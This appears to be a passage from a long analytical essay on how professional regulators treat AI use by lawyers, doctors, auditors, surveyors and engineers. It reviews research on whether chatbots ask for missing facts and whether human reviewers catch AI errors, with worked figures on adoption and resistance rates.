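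Authorisation took eight months. In its news release, the SRA says it looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot propose case law, which removes the risk of fictitious citations like those in *Ayinde*. It takes each step only with the client's approval. The firm agreed to closer oversight of claims in the launch phase, and like any law firm it must carry insurance. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong.

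By June 2026 Garfield had its first reported win at trial. The client was a freelancer whom a hospitality business hadn't paid for HR work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). She used Garfield to write to the business and then to start proceedings, and won £7,000. The business had a solicitor and a barrister. Owens (2026) notes in *A British AI law firm just won a court case* that a junior advocate, not the software, argued her case in court.

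One win doesn't show how good the documents usually are. But Garfield doesn't have to match a City litigator to be useful. The founder, Philip Young, got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because going to court cost too much.

The arrangement is a difficult case for the rule because the person who approves each step is not the person who is responsible. The freelancer could confirm the amount of her invoice and the date she sent it, but she probably couldn't tell whether a letter misstated the law. This mattered less at launch because Young, an experienced litigator, was looking at all the documents the system generated. He told Legal Futures that once he was confident in the results, he would check only a sample chosen by risk.

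After that change, every letter outside the sample is delegated to the machine, even though a named solicitor remains fully responsible. The client can still complain and claim on the insurance, but no lawyer has judged her case before the letter goes out.

The SRA seems comfortable with such firms. It has since authorised another, LawFairy, and a spokesperson told the International Bar Association's *Future of law* that it had done so in the same way as for any other firm. This is consistent with the view that existing duties are enough. It also means that a lot depends on how much each firm chooses to sample, and debt claims with standard documents and a £10,000 limit are a relatively safe way to test whether firms choose well.

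### Doctors and financial advisers

UK health regulators have agreed on a direction but have not yet written the rules. On 10 September 2026 the national commission on AI in healthcare published its report, which the Professional Standards Authority (PSA, 2026) welcomed for supporting both innovation and professional standards. A week later the PSA (2026) and 38 regulators and registers issued a joint statement of intent, committing to develop shared principles for the safe, ethical and effective use of AI. The registers cover practitioners such as counsellors and psychotherapists, who don't legally need a licence, so the principles could reach further than most professional rules.

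Until then, doctors have to work from their existing duties. Those duties don't specify whether the doctor who signs the apixaban renewal must recalculate the man's kidney function herself or may rely on a tool that her clinic has tested. The commission's plan to authorise products in stages could help, since a tool at an early stage would presumably need closer checking than one with a long record. Product and professional regulators would have to coordinate for that to work, and the joint statement at least suggests that the professional regulators intend to act together.

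Financial regulation instead holds the firm and its senior managers responsible. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms that this still applies when they use agentic AI. If a firm's AI agent advised the woman of 60 to give up her employer's pension, the firm could not blame the agent, and the regulator would know which manager to question.

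That manager might never have advised anyone on a pension. Her job is to make sure the firm's systems work, and she may be better placed to do that than an adviser who sees only his own clients. Her responsibility gives the firm a reason to test its software. But she is unlikely to notice that one client's husband has become forgetful, and making her responsible does not put anyone in the conversation who would follow up the remark.

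### Surveyors and engineers

McArdle and Benz place the surveyors' professional body, RICS, at the prescriptive end of the range. Its global standard on AI has been mandatory since March 2026, so a surveyor can face discipline for breaking the standard as well as for any poor work that results. Firms must keep a register of the risks of using AI in their work. Surveyors must record in writing whether they consider an output reliable, and tell clients in advance when and why they will use AI.

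The written record makes it harder to sign without thinking. A surveyor who relies on an automated valuation has to explain why the figure is reliable for this house, and may discover while explaining it that the model doesn't account for the damp in the cellar. But she could also paste the same sentence into every file. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare the records, not just check that they exist.

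Engineers in the United States have an older rule that was not written for AI. State laws generally allow a professional engineer to seal only work that she did herself or supervised in "responsible charge", which means under her direct control and personal supervision. It exists to stop engineers from selling their seals to people who have already finished a design.

When an engineer uses AI, "direct control" requires more than reviewing the finished design. Suppose a system designs the steel frame of a warehouse. If the engineer set the loads and safety margins, examined the main choices and was free to change them, she can make a good case that she controlled the design. If a client generated the drawings and sent them to her finished, she would be in much the same position as an engineer stamping a stranger's plans, even if she checked them and found no mistakes. Much depends on how licensing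 boards will interpret "direct control" when software makes thousands of small choices that no one sees.

### How the rules compare

| Profession | What a person must check | What to record | Whom to tell | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors, UK | Depends on the tool: all the source material, or only whether the result fits the company | Use of the tool and its effect on the audit | Clients, under the accountancy bodies' draft | Action by the FRC against the firm or the partner |
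| Lawyers, England and Wales | Every authority, against an official or reputable source | Firms may have to show training, approved tools and supervision | *Ayinde* sets no general duty to declare AI use | Costs, referral to the regulator, contempt in serious cases |
| Doctors, UK | Whatever a safe decision requires; shared principles on AI still to come | Ordinary clinical notes | The patient, as part of agreeing treatment | Discipline, up to removal from the register |
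| Financial firms, UK | Whatever the firm needs to meet its existing obligations | Ordinary regulatory records | Existing rules on dealing with clients | Action against the firm or its senior managers |
| Surveyors, RICS | Whether the output is reliable for its purpose | A written judgement, and a register of risks | Clients, in writing and in advance | Discipline by RICS |
| Engineers, US | The work as it develops, under direct control | The seal on the finished work | Anyone relying on the seal | Discipline by the state board |

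Insurers may end up enforcing much of the middle column. McArdle and Benz expect firms that can show how they assess and supervise AI to become easier to insure, while undocumented use could cause problems when a client makes a claim. A firm that would otherwise ignore its regulator's guidance because inspections are rare might follow it to keep its premium down.

### One policy for every profession

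New Jersey is considering a single model policy on generative AI for nearly all of its licensed occupations. Bill A4731, introduced in March 2026, would give the state's Division of Consumer Affairs six months to write the policy. Each licensing board would then have about nine months to adopt it, with whatever changes its profession needed. Two Assembly committees have approved the bill, but neither chamber has passed it, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

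A policy shared across professions is attractive because many boards have said little or nothing about AI, and some are too small to write good rules by themselves. Pharmacists and engineers both need to know which tools they may use, what client data they may enter and how to report a failure, and the answers could be much the same.

The analysis on Mondaq argues that a policy general enough for every profession may give too little guidance, while one detailed enough for doctors would suit engineers badly. For example, the instruction "Verify the output before relying on it" could apply to any profession, but it leaves out what each professional most needs to know, which is how much work counts as verification. A pharmacist could check a dose in a reference book within a minute, while an engineer might have to repeat the calculations for a bridge. A psychologist who receives an AI summary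 of a therapy session can compare it only with her memory or a recording.

The boards are supposed to supply that detail, but the bill doesn't ensure that they will do it well. A board could copy the bill's wording, change "professional" to "pharmacist" throughout and add nothing else. The bill doesn't require the Division to consult any particular profession, define a violation or set a penalty. Two boards could therefore treat the same mistake with the same tool very differently.

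The policy's definition of generative AI is also hard to apply, because it refers to systems that produce output with "limited or no human oversight". It is unclear whether the policy would cover a doctor who writes the prompt and corrects the draft, since she oversees the result closely but nobody oversees the software while it generates the text.

Since June 2026, everyone who signs a court filing in Florida has had to vouch that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule does not need to define AI, because it applies however the signer produced the filing. It makes the signer responsible and allows the court to punish violations. California passed a broader law in September 2026, which takes effect in January 2027. It covers what attorneys may not delegate, how they must verify AI-assisted material, and when they must tell a court that they used AI. It also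 requires them to review cited authorities personally.

California's law also weakens the claim that the general rule needs no new legislation. California lawyers already had duties of competence and honesty, and legislators still thought they needed to spell out what those duties require. Florida's narrow rule suggests that the extra detail can be short, but its drafters could write it because courts had already seen the same mistake many times. In professions where nobody has yet collected the typical failures, a board would have to guess which ones to address.

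### How much checking is enough

Some of the differences between regulators reflect how much work checking takes. At five minutes each, Al-Haroun's solicitor could have looked up all 45 citations in under four hours, for a claim worth £89.4 million. Each search would have given a clear answer, because a judgment is either in the National Archives or it isn't. The auditor with 2,000 contracts would need hundreds of hours to check them all, and would often be replacing one debatable opinion about risk with another. It makes sense to require a lawyer to check everything and to let an auditor rely on tests of the tool.

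Cost does not explain every disagreement. A tax tribunal had suggested that people could make AI research less risky by telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court in *Ayinde* thought this would not materially reduce the risk. Yet the FRC's contract example relies on a similar instruction, under which the language model refers a clause to the auditor when it is not certain enough. This is one of the few points at which she sees an individual classification before the sample is drawn.

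The FRC's version is safer because the firm first tests whether the tool refers ambiguous clauses, and a missed contract is only one part of the evidence on revenue. But a model that misreads a clause with high confidence will not refer it, and the tests can include only the ambiguities that somebody thought of. To guard against this, an auditor could read a few contracts at random from those the tool passed as low risk, but the guidance calls only for staying alert to signs of trouble in them while testing the others.

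Regulators also differ on whether the reviewer must form her own view before she accepts the machine's. The FRC offers this as one possible method, in which an auditor draws up her own list of the main risks in a company's accounts and then compares it with the machine's. The engineers' rule comes closer to requiring it, since an engineer can't control a design that she first sees when it is finished. The duty in *Ayinde* requires only that the authorities are real and say what the lawyer claims, so a lawyer could confirm every citation in an AI-written argument and file it without asking whether it was the right argument for this client.

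## Do AI systems miss facts that a professional would have asked for?

The four views first disagree on whether AI systems ask for missing facts as reliably as professionals do. If the systems do, little of the argument from context remains except its moral part, and the case for giving the work to whatever performs best becomes much stronger.

### Why exam scores can't settle it

An exam question already contains the facts that matter. If an examiner wrote up the pension case and mentioned the husband's forgetfulness, almost any candidate, human or machine, would see that it mattered. The adviser in the meeting heard only that the husband "used to do all this" and had to decide to ask what the client meant.

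Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether exam scores predict how well chatbots help people with no medical training in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They compared three models' scores on licensing-exam questions with the results members of the public got using the same models for problems on the same topics. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated.

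Exams can still reveal gaps in knowledge. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 language models on questions from four areas of planning, at five levels of difficulty from remembering a fact to evaluating a proposal. The models did better at analysis than at factual recall, which should have been easier. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because a "fact" in planning is often a local rule, which differs between places and changes over time. The models also did less well on judgements that combine several considerations. They typically failed by inventing regulations, confusing concepts or struggling with problems that have no agreed definition.

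Deng and colleagues suspect that such limits are built into the technology. That seems doubtful for local rules, which software with access to them could look up, just as a planner who moves to a new town has to. Conflicts between legitimate values, such as growth and environmental protection, are harder because no document contains the answer. The benchmark supplied the questions, so it can't show whether a model would have asked a resident about something the file left out.

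### 65 court cases turned into conversations

In November 2026 a team based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published a closer test of this problem in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 65 cases from 33 state and federal courts about people who had given legal advice without a licence. The cases concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law.

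The researchers rewrote each case as a first-person account followed by three requests. In one, a couple in Ohio have fallen behind on their mortgage and face foreclosure. They ask which documents to file in court, then ask for help writing them, and then ask whether there are other authorities to cite.

The researchers put these requests to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Seventeen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the researchers could run old versions much as their first users had. The other six were the free and paid models behind the most popular chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each conversation ran three times with the user's location and three times without it, which produced 26,910 responses (23 × 65 × 3 × 2 × 3).

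For every request, the researchers wrote a rubric based on the judge's reasoning. A chatbot could explain how foreclosure generally works, but if it told this couple which document to file, it had given legal advice, which US states generally reserve for lawyers. Labelling everything by hand would have taken almost 31 weeks, so the team had another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, apply the rubrics. To check its work, two of the researchers independently labelled 102 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

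κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two researchers reached 0.78 with each other, while the model reached 0.62 with one of them and 0.59 with the other, so the automatic labels are less reliable than human ones. If the errors run mostly in one direction, the overall rate could be off by several percentage points, although this would affect comparisons between models less.

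The models gave legal advice in 58.4% of the responses. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice more often, a trend that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0038). Company policy may be one reason. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped treating legal advice as a hazard in the document that sets out how its models should behave. Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, though the two models also differ in other ways.

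The chatbots suggested a lawyer or a legal aid organisation in 81.0% of responses, or 61.5% if only firm recommendations count. Newer models did this less often, but that trend is weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.077). For 22 of the 23 models, referrals became less frequent after the first exchange, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. Some of that drop may be harmless, since a person who has just suggested a lawyer wouldn't necessarily repeat the suggestion in the next answer.

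All these figures measure how often chatbots do a lawyer's work, but not how well, because an answer would get the same label whether it was excellent or disastrous.

### What the attorneys would have asked

To judge quality, Escher and colleagues recruited four attorneys, one in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury. Each read ten of the conversations. The attorneys found that chatbots had failed to ask for facts a sound analysis needs in all three fields.

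One personal injury attorney noted that chatbots hadn't asked car accident victims about neurological injuries. In this attorney's experience, clients "just focus on broken bones" or whatever seems most serious to them, so a lawyer has to ask about the rest. Someone who settles a claim for a broken arm may get nothing for memory problems she hadn't connected with the crash.

In the foreclosure example, homeowners asked how to stop a sheriff's sale of their house. Four models, including Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended ways to stop it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney would have started with the owners' finances, because they might qualify for an alternative to foreclosure, or a delay might help only if it gave them time to sell the house themselves for more money. The chatbots accepted the homeowners' framing, whereas the attorney wanted to begin with what Schön calls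 problem setting, which means deciding what the problem is before solving it.

The attorneys also criticised chatbots for giving directions instead of options. Lawyers' professional rules leave the goals of a case to the client, but Fable 5 laid out very specific steps. One attorney worried that its certainty would lead people to proceed alone, and thought they would rarely succeed.

Chatbots do ask some questions. An OpenAI model that offered to fill in an immigration form asked whether the user had overstayed a visa or had ever been arrested or removed from the country. The immigration attorney objected that no professional confidentiality protects the answers. The attorneys praised some responses for encouraging people to seek help and listing useful organisations.

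This part of the audit is much smaller than the first, covering 40 transcripts, some from models as old as November 2023. It reports themes rather than how often each failure occurred. The attorneys knew they were reading chatbots' answers and could see the researchers' labels. No human lawyers answered the same requests, so nobody knows how many would have asked about neurological injuries. The script was also fixed, so a chatbot that asked a question received the next request instead of an answer. The audit can therefore show that chatbots failed to ask for facts, but not how well they would have used them.

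### When users decide what to mention

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults either to talk freely with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and then had to name possible conditions and decide where to seek help.

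When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, and fewer than 34.5% of these participants named one in their final answers. People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used the models. Using the models made no significant difference to where people decided to seek help.

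Participants evidently didn't tell the models some facts, and they left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of the necessary information. Only seven of those users added symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Doctors also hear incomplete accounts at first, but they have learned to ask for more.

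These models date from 2024. One of the researchers, a GP, answers that objection in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*: studies of newer versions suggest that the same problems remain. Two benchmarks from 2026 partly bear this out:

- *CARE-Bench* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5, a patient's information in stages. When there wasn't yet enough to decide how urgent the case was, the models often recommended non-urgent care instead of asking for more.
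- *PSEBench* (2026) tested how models sort reports of safety incidents in healthcare. Some open-weight models usually reached the right verdict but scored as low as 36.5% at detecting missing information. The best closed models had high verdict scores, but these also hid uneven behaviour, and GPT-5 almost never referred ambiguous cases to a person.

Users' framing affects medical advice as well. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in which friends or relatives played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this greatly raised the odds of a changed recommendation, mostly towards less urgent care. In the same test, the system sent more than half of emergencies to slower care. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some of the failures result from how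 such tests are set up. For example, a test that demands one answer gives the model no chance to ask a question.

### Systems that developers have told to ask

If ordinary chatbots ask too little, developers can instruct them to ask more. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tried this with 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States, who described their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does. Two asked the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own questions.

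Some participants later reported what a clinician had diagnosed, and the researchers checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five suggestions. The four versions of the chatbot that asked questions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the ordinary version. The versions that asked standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the versions that chose their own questions, but this difference could be due to chance.

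An ordinary chatbot's failure to ask therefore seems to depend heavily on how its developer set it up. The result also counts somewhat against Polanyi's idea that no list can capture a diagnostic skill, because for everyday symptoms the list did at least as well as free choice. It is weaker evidence about doctors. Clinicians who read the same transcripts diagnosed less accurately than the AI, but they had not conducted the interviews and might have asked for other facts.

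*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ten primary care doctors with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in video consultations where both could question the patient. Fifteen actors played patients in 100 scenarios, and AMIE and the doctors as a group each handled every scenario. Other doctors marked the consultations against a 20-point checklist for each scenario. AMIE earned 86% of the points for taking the patient's history, and the doctors earned 78%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the doctors, and both took about nine minutes.

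AMIE's lead over the doctors was larger in observing and examining the patient, at 74% to 47%. The doctors tended to rely on conversation, while AMIE asked patients to perform movements on camera. But AMIE once failed to notice that an actor was moving the wrong knee. In separate automated tests, it scored only 29% at recognising mood and expression, cues that an adviser might pick up when a client mentions her husband. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because the researchers asked them to keep their own cameras off.

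### Real patients in a Boston clinic

Actors playing patients can reveal only what is in the script. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier, text-only version of AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5, with 100 real patients who had urgent appointments at a primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE while a doctor watched, then saw a clinician within five days. After eight weeks, three doctors established the final diagnosis from the patient's records.

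Of the 98 patients who completed both steps, AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 90% and put it first for 56%. Doctors who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnosis lists or the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Other systems may not share AMIE's weakness on cost. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), a Microsoft system that chooses its own tests was more accurate than generalist physicians in a simulation, with lower estimated testing costs.

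AMIE's interviews left few obvious gaps. Reviewers thought it had covered past illnesses inadequately in two cases, family history in four and medication in one. During the chat, it emerged that two other patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their appointment record. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, which the study didn't cover, so the researchers had to exclude both patients.

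AMIE missed at least one question that a doctor thought necessary. A supervising doctor asked a patient about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions on which supervisors added or corrected something. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says there were up to six such occasions, and that Google's parent company paid for the study. Google researchers also worked on the Fitbit and video studies.

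The clinic study can't show whether AMIE or the clinicians asked better questions. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and consult the full medical record. They also received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, so its questions may have helped them reach their diagnoses.

### How the three claims fare

The evidence that current AI systems lack information is limited to cases where nobody has given them access to it. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's plans were less practical partly because it had no records or physical examination. A clinic can connect the software to its records, and the video version could already observe some physical signs.

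In medicine, a system designed to interview patients asked actors playing patients for the expected facts at least as well as doctors did, so it is wrong to say that machines in general lack the skill of asking. Many general-purpose chatbots do lack it, including some of the leading models of mid-2026 in the foreclosure example. None of these studies compares an AI interviewer with a lawyer or a financial adviser.

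Professionals may still be better than AI systems at discovering facts that nobody expected to matter. The video study couldn't test this because its checklists contained facts already recognised as important, so neither a doctor nor a system could get credit for finding something unexpected. A checklist for pension advice would include the client's health and debts, but probably not her husband's memory. The cases of the two Boston patients with a different concern suggest that an AI interview can bring out such facts, though the patients may have volunteered them.

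The results count somewhat against the idea that only someone who cares will keep asking questions. One actor in the video study found AMIE thorough and said it always asked whether there was anything to add. Developers can apparently get that behaviour from a system with nothing at stake, although asking a routine final question is easier than following up an awkward hint. None of the studies addresses the moral objection to letting a machine decide.

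### A blind comparison on live cases

To settle the remaining uncertainty, researchers would have to compare AI and professionals on live cases, where nobody knows the important facts in advance. A legal aid service could randomly assign clients to a first interview with either an experienced lawyer or an AI system, with the same file available to each interviewer. A second lawyer would check every case for dangerous gaps before the advice took effect. Reviewers would compare the original advice without knowing whether a lawyer or an AI system had conducted the interview, and the researchers would follow the clients to see who kept their homes and whether a missing fact later came to light. They would also have to count the second lawyer's corrections in the results, since those corrections would prevent some of the bad outcomes.

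Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose one client in 50 has an unexpected circumstance that should change the advice, and lawyers discover it in 80% of those cases and the AI in 50%. Researchers would need about 40 such clients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which means about 2,000 clients per group. At the same rate, the Boston study, with 98 patients, would have included about two such cases.

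## Does professional review catch the machine's mistakes?

Most regulators let professionals use AI as long as a qualified person remains responsible for the work. This protects clients only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. A reviewer can also reject advice that was right, so a fair test has to count those errors as well as the mistakes the reviewer corrects.

### Two rates that measure useful review

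Review can improve the result only when the professional and the system disagree and one of them is right. Among the cases where only the system is right, the adoption rate is the share in which the professional switches to its answer. Among the cases where only the professional is right, the resistance rate is the share in which she keeps her own.

Someone who approves everything adopts all the correct advice and resists none of the wrong advice. Someone who ignores the system does the opposite. A useful reviewer needs high rates for both, and how high depends on who is usually right when they disagree. Let *A* be the number of cases in which only the system is right, and *B* the number in which only the professional is. Adding a reviewer beats using the system alone when:

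resistance rate × *B* > (1 − adoption rate) × *A*

The left side counts the machine's mistakes that she stops, and the right side counts the correct advice that she rejects. As systems improve, *A* grows relative to *B*, and the reviewer has to be more reliable for her review to be worthwhile. If the system is right in 19 out of 20 such disagreements, a reviewer who is equally good at rejecting wrong advice and accepting correct advice needs to be right 95% of the time to break even.

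### Forty-six physicians and a system that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates in dermatology. Their system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, and a language model answers from those passages and cites them. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

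Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one did worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. The published counts also reveal who was right to begin with:

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only the system | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
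| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). They were exercising some judgement, because people who simply deferred to the system would have resisted almost none of the wrong advice.

But the system alone was right in 473 + 171 = 644 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave. They stopped 31 of its mistakes, but they turned down correct advice 61 times, and in six cases they gave up an answer they and the system both had right. Their review therefore left 36 fewer right answers than the system had alone. A perfect reviewer would have added 48, for a total of 473 + 48 + 171 = 692, or 94.0%. If the physicians had rejected wrong advice and accepted correct advice at the same rate, they would have needed a rate of about 78% to match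 the system.

The citations strongly influenced what the physicians did. Physicians adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported it, compared with 34.0% when they thought none did. They resisted wrong advice in 34.8% of cases (8 of 23) when a citation seemed to support it, compared with 92.0% (23 of 25) when none did. Chanda and colleagues think the danger comes from sources that cover the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to settle the question.

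These last figures come from 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the citations themselves, so the harder questions may have been the ones where a wrong answer looked well supported. But the study made everyone answer first and judge every source, which few doctors would do in a busy clinic. It also had no group that reconsidered their answers without help, so some of the overall gain may have come from reconsidering.

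Multiple-choice questions understate what a professional can add from context, because the professional and the system get the same facts and there is no patient to examine or question. In a clinic, a doctor may know something that the system doesn't, which increases *B*, the number of cases in which only the professional is right. At the rates Chanda and colleagues measured, *B* would have had to be about twice as large for review to match the system.

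The test format probably also inflated the system's score. The questions came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data, and each listed the right answer among the options. On open-ended questions based on newer case reports, the same model with CORA's search answered 62.2% correctly. The formats differ too much for a direct comparison, but clinical work is more like the open-ended test.

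### Nearly 400 radiologists and 117,000 scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 389 radiologists in routine care at a large health system as they read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Between 2019 and 2022, eight sites introduced software that flags suspected clots.

The radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. In every 1,000 scans, they rejected about 17 of its 107 flags and diagnosed about 16 clots it had not flagged. If those 16 diagnoses were right, the software alone would have missed about one clot in seven, so the radiologists' review was valuable.

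The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned from later results that the software was usually right. They may also have stopped looking as hard, or worried about being sued if they dismissed a flag and a clot turned up. We can't tell which from the falling rate alone. The averages also hide big differences between radiologists. After years of use, some still rejected half the flags, while others accepted nearly all.

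Meanwhile, the number of scans rose by 16% after the software arrived, and the average radiologist's monthly total went from 5.3 to 10.4. The time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours, but that interval doesn't measure how long anyone looked at the images. Death rates after 30 days, 90 days and a year stayed roughly the same. This is reassuring, but only about one scan in ten led to a diagnosis of a clot, so slightly worse review would hardly change the death rate among everyone scanned.

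Follow-up scans provide limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The percentages imply that in 48 of these, a radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged. On the second scan, neither found a clot in 54% of those patients, only the radiologist found a clot in 31%, and both did in 15%. In about 26 other patients, a radiologist had rejected the software's flag. On their second scan, neither found a clot in 65%, but both found a clot in 31%.

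Those 31% look like missed clots, but they amount to only about eight people, and some of the clots may have formed after the first scan. A clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong either, because treatment can dissolve a clot within weeks. Doctors also order repeat scans mostly for patients who worry them, so the patients scanned twice may not be typical. Nobody checked the original disagreements against an independent reading, so the study is better evidence of how radiologists behave with the software than of whether their overrides help.

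### From the first experiments to current trials

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main earlier experiments, which pointed to both ways review can fail. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

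In 2024 Goh and colleagues found the opposite problem when they gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. They had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the rest, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 apparently gained almost nothing from a tool that did much better than they did. The trial didn't establish why, but they may have asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

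More recent trials show clearer benefits. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that they had customised to work with a clinician and combine their two opinions. Among 70 clinicians, accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. However, according to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues in *AI Consilium* (2026), the teams did not show an advantage over the AI working alone.

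In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro's *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and had to gather the facts themselves. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

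The study also shows that a common measure of overreliance, how often professionals agree with a machine's wrong answer, exaggerates the machine's influence. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who never saw it did so 38.8% of the time, because the same case can mislead both a person and a machine. The advice therefore explains at most the 17-point difference, which could be chance because there were so few cases.

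Bokov and colleagues cite two 2026 reviews in which clinicians assisted by language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, though results varied widely and many of the studies had a risk of bias. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies that found clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

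This evidence supports giving professionals AI more clearly than it supports adding a professional to an AI system. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues went further in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, they think AI alone will probably soon do better at five basic cognitive tasks than physicians or physician-controlled combinations of the two. Most of the trials above, however, supplied the facts of the case, as an exam does.

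### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. People may accept wrong advice from other people in much the same way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice but were led to believe it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A firm might therefore have much the same problem if it replaced its AI with a confident senior colleague.

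The bias also affects reviewers when the machine fails to flag a problem. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Unlike a wrong suggestion, a missing one gives the reviewer nothing on the screen to question. The same would be true of a dosing tool that silently renewed a prescription it should have stopped.

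Flawed AI advice can mislead even professionals trained in AI. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training, those who received deliberately flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

In theory, time pressure makes all of this worse, but there is little direct evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. Using advice well seems to take time. Consultations with the Spanish assistant lasted 10.7% longer, and in a later trial by Goh, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. A clinic that relies on careful review to keep AI safe therefore can't count on the AI to save time as well.

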